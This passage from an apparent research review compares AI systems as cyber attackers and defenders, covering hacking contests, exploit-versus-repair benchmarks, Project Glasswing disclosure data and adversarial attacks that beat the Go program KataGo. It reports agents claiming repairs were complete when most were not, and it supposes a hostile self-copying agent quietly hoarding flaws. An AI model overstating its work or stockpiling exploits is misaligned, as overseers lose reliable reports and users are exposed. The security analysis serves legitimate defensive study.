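Reliability mattered more than technical sophistication in the final. An ordinary fuzzer, run under good conditions, could trigger 34 of the 63 planted flaws, but several finalists missed some of these because they ran out of disk space or used the wrong settings. The second- and third-placed systems stopped working well before the end. Another system crashed after producing more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw. Team Atlanta's system won with 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, mostly because it kept running. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that dependably applied basic techniques would have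 finished in the top three.

This contest had no live opponent. The judges tested each patch against triggering inputs from all seven teams, which is stricter than testing it only against the input its own system had found. But no system studied a rival's patch and looked for a way around it, and nobody attacked the defensive systems. The high success rates therefore show how well automated systems can find and repair flaws without active opposition. Zhang and colleagues suggest attacks on rivals' patches as a format for a future contest.

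All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software, and DARPA and its partner agency offered another $1.4 million in prizes for applying them to software that critical infrastructure depends on. Adoption has been harder because the systems were built to run on large groups of cloud computers, while many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers who need something that runs cheaply on one machine. A follow-up project, OSS-CRS, has begun adapting the technology for these projects.

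### Fifteen-minute battles

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 live matches between two teams of AI agents on a commercial hacking platform. Each team received an identical computer with vulnerable software and ran two agents at once, one to protect its own machine and one to break into the other team's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

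The defending agent appeared to do better than the attacking agent. It patched at least one flaw in 25 of the 46 cases (54.3%), while the attacking agent gained entry in 13 (28.3%). If the two rates were equal, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

But patching one flaw does not make a machine safe, and some defenders took services down by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. When Balassone and colleagues counted only cases in which the defender patched a flaw and kept every service fully available, the defenders' success rate fell to 23.9%, and the difference from the attackers' 28.3% was no longer statistically significant. Requiring that no intruder get in at any point lowered the defenders' rate to 15.2%, which was still not significantly different from the attackers' rate.

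Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but the data are too sparse to establish that. Under the strictest standard, attackers led by 13 percentage points, with a plausible range from a 30-point lead for attackers to a 4-point lead for defenders. The defenders' 15.2% success rate under that standard also makes defense look worse than it was. Attackers never breached 33 of the 46 machines, but only seven of those counted as complete defenses, because in the rest the defender had patched nothing or a service had gone down. For an owner who cares only about keeping intruders out, the defenders succeeded 72% of the time, though often because the attacker was slow or incompetent.

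The conditions were unequal too. A defending agent had the administrator's password and could read everything on its machine, while an attacking agent started with only a network address. That is realistic, since owners usually know their systems better than intruders do. The time limit also helped the defenders, but less realistically, because attacks take several steps. Only one of the 46 attackers gained full control of a machine before time ran out. People also had to redirect the agents at times, so the contests weren't fully autonomous.

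Both sides started at the same moment with the same general-purpose model, so the matches did not test the effect of a specialized security model or of a head start like the one Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations. The model is also far weaker than current ones. Stronger models would probably make fewer careless changes to login settings, but they would also get further in 15 minutes of attacking.

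Two of the seven researchers worked at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. A later paper from the company, *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), reports that its defensive agent contained attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower. The same attacks fully compromised both robots when they had no such defender. This is evidence that the agent is better than no defender, but not that it would beat an attacker who had studied it.

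### The same flaw from both sides

If attackers and defenders work on different flaws, one side may do better only because its flaws were easier. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, avoided this problem by giving AI systems the same flaw to exploit in one task and repair in another. Their first set had 209 publicly known memory flaws. In both tasks the system received the same crash report, so it did not have to find the flaw first.

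| Model | Successful attacks | Successful repairs | Repair minus attack, percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 |

GPT-5.3-Codex, the older of the two OpenAI models, repaired more flaws than it successfully attacked, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.5 carried out 40 more successful attacks than its predecessor but only three more successful repairs. Two models are too few to show that attack is improving faster than repair in general, and the older model already repaired 84% of the flaws, which left less room for improvement in repair.

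The balance also varied with the type of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 flaws in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it, but repaired only 11 of them. An attacker needs only one sequence of events that triggers such a flaw, while a repair has to work for every part of the program that might still use that memory.

AI models may have seen exploits and fixes for public flaws during training, so Heldt and colleagues built a second set of five nonpublic software environments. Four contained flaws they had investigated themselves, including some they had reported privately that nobody had yet fixed. The fifth was a custom variant of a protocol. They scored seven AI systems, including ones based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair also had to keep the software working.

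| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for a repair. Results varied as much between systems as between environments. Opus 5 averaged 0.60 at attack and 0.22 at repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 at attack and 0.23 at repair. In a third set of tasks, on cryptographic weaknesses, repair scores were higher in both environments.

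In a separate experiment with the newer GPT-6 Sol, whether repair or attack came out ahead depended on one environment. Repair led attack by 0.07 over 15 matched pairs of tasks, but attack led by 0.17 without environment A, which contributed three of the pairs. Telling the model where in the code to look raised the average repair score by 0.11, but only one of nine pairs improved and the other eight were unchanged.

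### What a higher repair score would mean

Heldt and colleagues warn against reading these results to mean that defenders are ahead wherever the repair score is higher, because the two tasks have different standards of success. An attack succeeds if one input does what the attacker wants. A repair has to stop that input, and in the nonpublic environments it also had to leave the software's ordinary functions intact. Partial credit makes the comparison harder, since an attack score of 0.5 and a repair score of 0.5 don't represent equal amounts of harm done and prevented.

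For the 209 public flaws, a repair passed if the patched program could be built and the known exploit no longer worked. Nobody checked whether the program still worked as intended. Some of GPT-5.5's 178 repairs are probably faulty, since many patches in the AI Cyber Challenge passed automatic tests but failed human inspection.

Even perfectly comparable scores wouldn't determine who wins. GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that did better at repair, repaired 84% of the flaws and successfully attacked 77% of them. Suppose a program has ten flaws, the same model works for both sides, and each outcome is independent. The chance that the defender misses at least one flaw that the attacker exploits is about 74%. A defender can therefore have the higher success rate and still usually lose, because the attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw it can exploit.

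On the other hand, a defender with a lower score can win if it has time to try again. It can test a repair, discard it if it fails, and switch off the vulnerable feature in the meantime. To do this, the defender must recognize when a repair has failed, and the agents were poor judges of this. In a sample of records from the nonpublic environments, nine of the 12 repairs that agents claimed were complete received less than full marks.

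### Attacking the repair

Heldt and colleagues also tested whether repairs held up against other exploits. They looked at intervals in a defender's work when the software did not change, the original exploit no longer succeeded, and the researchers had tried at least one other exploit. Another exploit worked in 92 of these 524 intervals, or about 18%. Some intervals captured unfinished work that the defender might have gone on to improve, and many came from the same sessions, so 18% is not the failure rate of finished patches. A more inventive attacker might also have found exploits that the researchers did not try.

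In another experiment, attacker and defender took turns on the same software, and the attacker could read each patch before responding. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender submitted changes to the code. However, the rules gave the attacker the win whenever a patch broke the software or prevented it from being built, even if no attack succeeded. Heldt and colleagues examined only five rounds closely enough to establish what had happened to the patch. In one of them, the defender stopped the original exploit, the attacker read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

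In 2016, Mechanical Phish's developers did not run their heavier analysis on rivals' patches for fear of traps, and they knew of no team that did. An attacker with a current language model can read a patch as text, and open-source projects publish their patches.

If a repair service's task is only to stop the reported exploit, all 524 intervals would have counted as successes. To do better, its developers have to define the task as resisting further attacks and give the service an attacker to practice against. Shellphish, the team behind Mechanical Phish, did a simple version of this in the AI Cyber Challenge, where its new system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch. All of the system's patches were judged correct, although Zhang and colleagues think it was partly lucky in which flaws it patched. It earned less than a third of the winner's points for patching.

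## Does it help defenders to search their own systems first?

In most of these contests, the attacker and defender started at the same time. A real software company can search its own products long before an attacker does and fix flaws before they lead to a contest.

A company that searches first has several advantages. It has the source code its programmers wrote, while attackers often have only the machine code that customers receive. It has permission to test, so it can crash its own servers repeatedly without breaking the law or alerting anyone. An AI developer may give it a powerful model before attackers can get one. It can also fix a flaw in every copy of the product, while an attacker who finds the same flaw can exploit only the copies that remain unfixed. Not every defender has all of these advantages. Anyone can read open-source code, and early access to a model stops mattering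 once attackers have a comparable one.

### Do flaws run out?

The benefit of searching first depends on how many flaws there are. Suppose a product has 1,250 flaws, all equally easy to find, and its developer removes 1,000. An attacker's search will then find only a fifth as many as before. If the product has 100,000 flaws, removing 1,000 reduces the attacker's finds by only 1%. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model, diligent defenders win partly because the software has only ten flaws.

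If few flaws were left, separate searchers would keep finding the same ones. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for zero-day flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers, phones and other software, and estimated that someone else finds 15% to 20% of them within a year. Both rates are too low to suggest that flaws were about to run out.

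AI search has produced even less overlap so far. Anthropic's public ledger lists about 26,000 flaws found by its models, and VulnCheck, a security company, counted two marked as duplicates. That count understates the overlap, because fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached the software's maintainers, and Anthropic checks for existing fixes before it reports a flaw.

A stronger model can also find many flaws that a weaker one missed. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. A defender who has found every flaw its own model can detect is therefore fairly safe from attackers with similar or weaker models, but not from an agent with a better one. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that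 AI could eventually end the era of zero-days. For that to happen, defenders would have to remove flaws faster than programmers and their AI coding systems add new ones.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026. The project gave twelve launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, access to Mythos Preview for defensive work on their own products and on open-source software. About 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access, but the public did not. IBM joined in May, and in June Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations.

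Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published after the first month, reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic said it withheld the details because publishing them before the flaws were patched would put users at risk.

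Public records provide a separate check. A disclosed flaw normally gets an entry in an international list that names the affected product and often the finder. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, used these entries to compare 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's terms barred from using its models. The comparison ran from six months before the launch to six months after it.

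Relative to the Chinese firms, the Glasswing firms increased their disclosures by about 120%, or 36 more flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, those that allow more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. The model also found flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. Disclosures of these rose about as much as disclosures of memory errors, which are easy for AI to confirm because they crash the program.

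Most of the new disclosures don't seem to have been old reports the firms had held back, because the median time between reserving a place on the list and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22. The firms' own teams found about 32 flaws per firm each month, up from four. Reports from outside researchers roughly tripled even though they had no access to Mythos, so the firms' own searches clearly left flaws for others to find.

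Attackers had earlier exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms, mainly because attackers were exploiting a smaller share of the flaws by the time the firms disclosed them. But Mosk found no change in the number of the Glasswing firms' flaws that were exploited relative to 26 large firms outside China.

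Both results can be true even if searching prevents no attacks. Suppose attackers exploited 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws. If a search adds 1,200 flaws that no attacker is using, the exploited share falls from 1.4% to 0.64%, although attackers exploit as many flaws as before. Mosk attributes the fall to this kind of dilution but calls the explanation "suggestive rather than established".

There is therefore no sign that disclosing so many flaws helped attackers, which was a real danger. There is also no evidence yet that Glasswing deprived attackers of flaws they would otherwise have used. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September before the program began, so any benefit could appear later. According to Mosk, the counts are precise enough to rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate increase or decrease.

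### Are Chinese and Russian firms a fair comparison?

The excluded firms are a useful comparison because they couldn't get Mythos even if they wanted it. Mosk also checked for other causes of the gap and found no effect when the launch was treated as if it had happened a year earlier. After the launch, monthly disclosures of flaws in Chinese products rose from 157 to 193, so a Chinese clampdown on disclosure is unlikely to explain the gap.

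But Anthropic chose its partners, and they are among the largest software makers. Five companies, several of them makers of internet routers, account for about two-thirds of the Chinese group's flaws. Chinese rules also require companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restrict what researchers may publish. These differences don't distort the result if they stay constant, but the result would be distorted if large American firms had been about to speed up anyway. Including the Russian firms doesn't resolve this, because they added only ten flaws to the comparison.

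The Chinese firms also lacked Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released to the public in February 2026. When Mosk allowed for a separate effect starting then, the estimated increase due to Mythos fell from about 120% to about 63%. Some of the doubling may therefore have come from models that many other defenders could use.

Compared with the 26 large firms outside China, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for that rise was weaker. The comparison ends in May because some of the 26 may have joined the program in June, so it leaves out the biggest increases, which came later. The May cutoff also means that the finding of no change in the number of exploited flaws covers only two months of disclosures after the launch.

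The Chinese group is a poor guide to attacks because evidence of exploitation typically appears about 175 days after a flaw is disclosed in a Chinese product, but on the same day for Glasswing firms. Mosk's study is good evidence that strong models help well-funded defenders find more flaws, but much weaker evidence about how attackers responded.

### From discovery to installed patch

After a search finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm it is real, report it, and write, test and publish a patch. Customers then have to install it. Anthropic had Mythos scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published figures for several of these steps as of May 22, 2026.

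| Step | Number of flaws |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos rated the flaw high or critical | 6,202 |
| People had checked it | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Maintainers had received a report of a high or critical flaw | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched it | 75 |

Maintainers asked to receive some of the reported flaws unchecked. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. About five months into the program, maintainers had fixed only 202 of the roughly 26,000 flaws in the ledger, or 0.8%, by VulnCheck's count. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were on the way.

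Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, users of an Anthropic security product patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Mosk found that the Glasswing firms took no longer than before to fix flaws reported through one outside program, and that Linux distributors still typically shipped fixes within a day. But these figures cover only flaws that somebody fixed and disclosed. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have, while Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious ones in the first month. Although the partners included more than those 13 firms, a large hidden backlog is likely.

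Installing a patch adds another delay, during which attackers can use the patch to find the flaw. In a 2026 campaign against PaperCut's print-management software, an attacker used hundreds of AI agents to exploit recently disclosed flaws. The agents took control of their first real system in under four hours, and the attacker compromised at least 440 installations in 48 countries. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says in its 2026 annual report that even hackers linked to governments often use flaws that victims could have patched. A patch may also fail against a slightly different attack.

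### When attackers multiply

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models how much these delays matter if attackers multiply while a flaw stays open, for example because criminals share a working exploit. In the model, new flaws appear at rate γ and defenders discover each one at rate δ. Discovered flaws wait in a queue, and defenders can patch them at rate μ. Because new flaws keep joining the queue, the effective patching rate is μ − γ. Each attacker attracts others at rate λ, and at rate θ it exploits the flaw and leaves. The number of attackers therefore grows at rate κ = λ − θ.

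The average number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

Suppose the number of attackers on each open flaw doubles every week, and defenders close a third of the open flaws every week. After one week, two-thirds of the flaws remain open with twice as many attackers on each, so the total number of attackers has grown by a third. The total keeps growing by a third every week, with the attackers concentrated on the few flaws that stay open longest. If defenders close two-thirds of the open flaws each week, the total shrinks by a third each week instead.

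In Cosandal and colleagues' example, γ is 0.8, μ is 1, δ is 0.25, λ is 0.4 and θ is 0.25, and attackers discover each flaw independently at a rate of 0.4. Attackers grow at a rate of 0.15, slower than both discovery (δ, 0.25) and effective patching (0.2), and each flaw is exploited 34 times on average. If AI doubles λ, the attackers' discovery rate, δ and μ, attackers grow at a rate of 0.55. Effective patching rises to 1.2, but δ rises only to 0.5, which is slower than attackers grow, so the average number of exploits is no longer finite. The same formula gives the other two results in the table.

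| Attackers | Defenders | Average exploits per flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original speed | Original speed | 34 |
| Original speed | Doubled | 0.9 |
| Doubled | Doubled | No finite average |
| Doubled | Patching doubled, discovery tripled | 3 |

Glasswing was an attempt to create the situation in the second row, in which defenders speed up first. The last two rows show how sensitive the outcome can be to one defensive rate.

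These rates are illustrative, and real attackers eventually run out of targets. In another version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw, and the average stays finite. But an agent that copies itself might not lose interest, and it could multiply without waiting for criminals to share anything.

The model also holds only when flaws reach the queue more slowly than defenders can patch them. A search that uncovers thousands of old flaws at once can violate that condition, and then the queue keeps growing. Cosandal and colleagues found that the best way to divide a fixed total capacity between discovery and patching is to make δ equal to μ − γ. Open-source projects seem to be far from that balance, so paying for more maintainers may now protect users better than searching for more flaws.

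### Old software and missing models

A patch doesn't help an organization that can't install it, and many organizations still run products whose makers have stopped issuing fixes. A better search can even leave these organizations worse off, because a patch for the current version may reveal a flaw that the old version shares. Security specialists quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* also pointed to weak passwords and badly configured systems, which searching a software maker's code won't uncover.

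Other organizations can't get the best models. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to obtain licenses before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. Businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

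Open models, which anyone can download, are a partial substitute. The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced one of them, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. A defender that depends on Kimi K3 can keep up with criminals who also use it, but not with a hostile agent as capable as the best closed models.

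Organizations outside Glasswing still get some of its benefit. Everyone who uses the partners' products can install their patches. Mosk also found that outside researchers moved to other code. After the launch, those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in those products, and about two and a half times as many in the products of other companies outside China. Part of the 57% drop may be the continuation of an earlier decline, and the typical researcher reports very few flaws in any case.

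### Clear signals and live systems

In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, argued that attackers may also find AI easier to use than defenders do. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so an AI agent can try one, check the result and try again without human help. Defenders rarely get such a clear signal, because a network with no sign of intrusion may still contain an intruder that nobody has noticed.

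Defenders also act on systems that people are using. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's warning that a patch could cut off remote access or a new firewall rule could stop part of a business. Company directors may see little difference between such a disruption and an attack, except that they "can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". Chismon concluded that a person has to weigh and answer for each defensive action, so defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers do.

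This argument is strong for changes to live networks. The Cyber Grand Challenge supports it, since Mechanical Phish lost more points by patching than it would have lost by doing nothing. The argument applies much less to searching for flaws, because a defender's agent gets the same clear signal as an attacker's when it crashes a test copy of a program, and it can try a repair on that copy too. Attackers also get unclear feedback, because they can't be sure that nobody has noticed them.

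Chismon suggests judging each automated action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. For example, a bounded service might be allowed to block one suspicious address for ten minutes but need a person's approval to disconnect a hospital. In its annual report six weeks later, the NCSC said the structural advantage would remain with defenders, because they own their systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what counts as acceptable behavior. It added that defenders would need investment and discipline to realize it.

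### Have attacks increased?

If AI were helping attackers much more than defenders, attacks should eventually rise. When Chismon's argument appeared, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that no such rise had been observed by November 3, although the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than 1,000 flaws in the previous month. But Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned that an unprecedented rise in incidents might come soon.

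The NCSC issued another warning on December 1, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, which had no planted flaws. The agency advised organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The test measured AI capability and doesn't show how often attackers use AI this way.

The lack of a rise through early November is evidence against the prediction that a flood of disclosures would immediately lead to many more attacks. It may mean that defenders were getting to the flaws first. But it could also mean that attackers did not yet have comparable models, were still doing well enough with stolen passwords, or had launched new attacks that nobody had detected.

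An unbounded agent could also collect flaws quietly and use them all at once, and until then the attack rate would look normal. Ablon and Bogart estimated that other people discover 5.7% of such flaws by chance each year. At that rate, the agent would still have more than half of its collection after ten years. Defenders searching with a comparable model could shrink the collection much faster, but the flaws would still work on machines whose owners hadn't installed the patches.

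## Does a specialist defender beat a general attacker in its own field?

A defender that protects one kind of target seems to have an advantage over an agent that must be good at everything, because the defender's developers can spend all their effort on one problem. If specialists always won in their own fields, a hostile agent would meet a stronger opponent wherever it attacked. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) makes this argument for computer security, pointing out that models specialized for programming have outperformed larger general ones. But the programming results it cites are from 2021 and 2023, which is old for this field.

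### What makes a system a specialist

People use the word "specialist" for different kinds of systems. Some have narrow training, like a chess engine that has learned only from chess positions. Others have broad knowledge but a narrow task, like Drexler's translator. A system can also have narrow permissions, which limit what it can do regardless of what it knows. For example, a bank might use a model that is capable of rewriting all the bank's software, but only allow it to read log files and raise alarms.

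The claim that specialists win is mostly about narrow training, while the safety of bounded services depends on their tasks and permissions. Drexler accepts that limiting a system's knowledge can help keep it safe, but he uses the example of a translator to argue that a bounded task doesn't require bounded knowledge. Translation doesn't need a formal definition either, because training data, scoring and resource limits determine the task.

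Breadth also doesn't always require a larger model. Drexler cites a Google system that learned 12 language pairs with no more parameters than a single-pair model and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. He leaves open how many other tasks resemble translation. Defending a network is less like translation, since the defender has to change machines that people are using while an opponent tries to mislead it. Still, a bounded defender can have as much knowledge as the agent it faces, so Drexler's plan doesn't depend on narrow training being better.

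### Where narrow training wins

Chess is the usual example of a specialist beating a generalist. Stockfish, a free chess engine, plays far better than any human, while the general language models that met in a 2025 tournament on Google's Kaggle platform still gave away pieces. General models have improved a great deal since then, but an engine that examines millions of positions per second has an advantage when the rules never change and every game has a clear result. However, a general agent can run Stockfish too, so specialized skill gives a defender an advantage only if the attacker can't get the same tool.

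Sorting documents by security category is a similar task. In *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026), a small fine-tuned model beat leading general models by 15 to 20 percentage points on a fixed scheme with 51 subcategories, and by 7.4 points on real data. Fine-tuning mostly taught the model to stick to the scheme, whereas GPT-5 sometimes invented subcategories.

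The evidence is more mixed for active defense. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested alias2-mini, a small security model that Alias Robotics makes for organizations that can't send their data to outside servers. The attacker always used Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading general model. They report that alias2-mini matched the defensive results of Opus 4.6 in several tests and, in one, detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 did.

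On simulated networks of 6 and 30 machines, the two defenders, alias2-mini and Opus, did almost equally well with every strategy. When one agent controlled every machine, the attacker captured none of its targets. With no defender, it captured all 6 on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. alias2-mini secured the machines in 3 to 5 minutes, while Opus took 4 to 15. But the tests measured only captured targets, and on the larger network both models succeeded by making every server unreachable, which would presumably have shut out the company's customers too.

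The faster detection was seen on a more realistic company network, where alias2-mini noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus after about two hours. The speedup is closer to sixfold than tenfold, and detecting the attacker earlier did not change the outcome.

| Defender | Machines lost, out of 13 | Length of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| alias2-mini | 11 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
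| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 hours 9 minutes |

alias2-mini never changed the domain passwords. Four hours in, one of its agents turned off password login on its own machine without setting up another way in, and locked itself out for good. Opus did change the passwords, but it left the factory password on the monitoring system, where the attacker read a new one in the logs.

In a military scenario, neither defender lost a machine. However, alias2-mini put firewall rules on the wrong computer and monitored the wrong part of the network, so the strong passwords already in place probably explain most of its success. Each result comes from a single run, and the instructions were not adapted for the smaller model. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that a small model can carry out a standard security checklist than that it can outthink a general attacker.

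### Who finds more software flaws?

General models have overtaken one kind of specialist, the scanner that searches code for patterns its programmers listed. *RealVuln* (2026) scores tools out of 100 and penalizes missed flaws more than false alarms. The best pattern-based scanner scored 17.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 51.7. Of two AI systems built specifically for security, one scored 73.0 and the other 8.4, so specialization alone is a poor guide to how good a product is.

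General models also find flaws that older tools tend to miss. In *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026), AI agents studied known flaws and looked for similar ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. They found 40, including three duplicates, and several were complex logic errors that conventional fuzzers struggle to find. The agents then used flaws from V8 to find 19 more in the corresponding parts of Firefox and Safari, including one duplicate.

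*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) applies one general procedure to Windows drivers, the Linux and Apple kernels, device firmware and web applications. This breadth is useful to an attacker who wants to change targets. Many organizations could also afford such a search. An OpenAI run that found 948 flaws in Linux cost about $1.2 million, or roughly $1,300 per flaw (cited in *Look Here, Then Decide*, 2026).

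Specialized software tends to do better in comparisons that keep the AI model the same and change only the software around it. The system in *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) found 34% to 370% more flaws than the general agent Claude Code and Team Atlanta's winning system from the AI Cyber Challenge, across two models and two sets of tests. When its AI agent judges a piece of code safe, it must add the assumption behind that judgment to the program as a check. A fuzzer then tries to find an input that breaks the check.

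In a color-conversion library that Luo and colleagues describe, two parts of the program can disagree on how many color channels an image has, although a reader of the code would conclude that they always agree. One format skips the check that compares the two counts, so a crafted file can make one count 13 and the other 1, and the program reads past the end of its memory. An agent that only investigates code it finds suspicious would never test whether the counts agree. A second AI model might also assume that they do, which is why Luo and colleagues use a fuzzer.

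Specialized software helps with repairs too. *ExploreRepair* (2026) repaired 39.6% of flaws with GPT-5.6 Luna, while Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, repaired 34.3% with the same model and the same hint about where to look. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the figures were 71.6% and 43.8%. ExploreRepair runs several agents on each flaw, so some of its lead may come from using more computing power. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) found no overall winner on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. General coding agents handled a wider range of flaws, while repair-specific agents were more efficient and easier to control.

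None of these comparisons gives a specially trained model and a general one the same tools and budget, so they don't establish which kind of training is better. They do show that a general model often works better inside software designed for the job. Attackers can build such software too, and a system like Code-Augur is as useful to them as to defenders.

### A superhuman specialist that kept losing

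The best-known test of a specialist against an opponent looking for its weaknesses comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, had learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacking program could query a frozen copy of KataGo without limit but had no access to its weights.

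The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The researchers then prohibited KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another attacker against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically rated its own chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at a setting already much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful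 home computer, it still lost 72% of the time.

The attacker was a poor Go player that lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began winning again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested later versions of KataGo and two stronger defenses. The first put KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, and the second was a new Go program with a different type of neural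 network.

| Go program | Positions examined per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 97% |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Retrained, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retrained, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| New type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. Another attacker beat the nine-round version 81% of the time when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% of the time at 4,096. Learning to resist a known attack also took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defenses. But the attacker that won 42% of its games took only about a quarter as much computing to train as its opponent, counting the opponent's original training.

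The successful attacks were mostly variations on the ring. People can easily teach a beginner to spot it, yet the programs failed to generalize from one version to the next. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (December 2025) still listed such attacks among the imperfections of programs trained this way. That study uses a different kind of program, which proves who wins a local fight by accounting for the opponent's possible replies. Such a proof leaves no blind spot to exploit, but it applies to only a small part of the board.

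### Average skill and worst-case resistance

KataGo's rating measured how often it beat ordinary opponents. Let q(s) be the share of those opponents who use strategy s, and w(s) the program's chance of winning against it. Then

average skill = the sum of q(s) × w(s) over all strategies

worst-case resistance = the smallest w(s)

Suppose ring positions arise in one ordinary game in 10,000 and the program always loses those games. Fixing the flaw would raise its average win rate by only 0.01 percentage points, so practice against ordinary opponents provides almost no pressure to fix it. But an attacker who can create a ring in every game would win every game. Making the program better at everything else would raise its rating without helping it in ring positions.

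This is also why no single ranking of strength predicts who wins. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacking program, and the attacking program beats KataGo.

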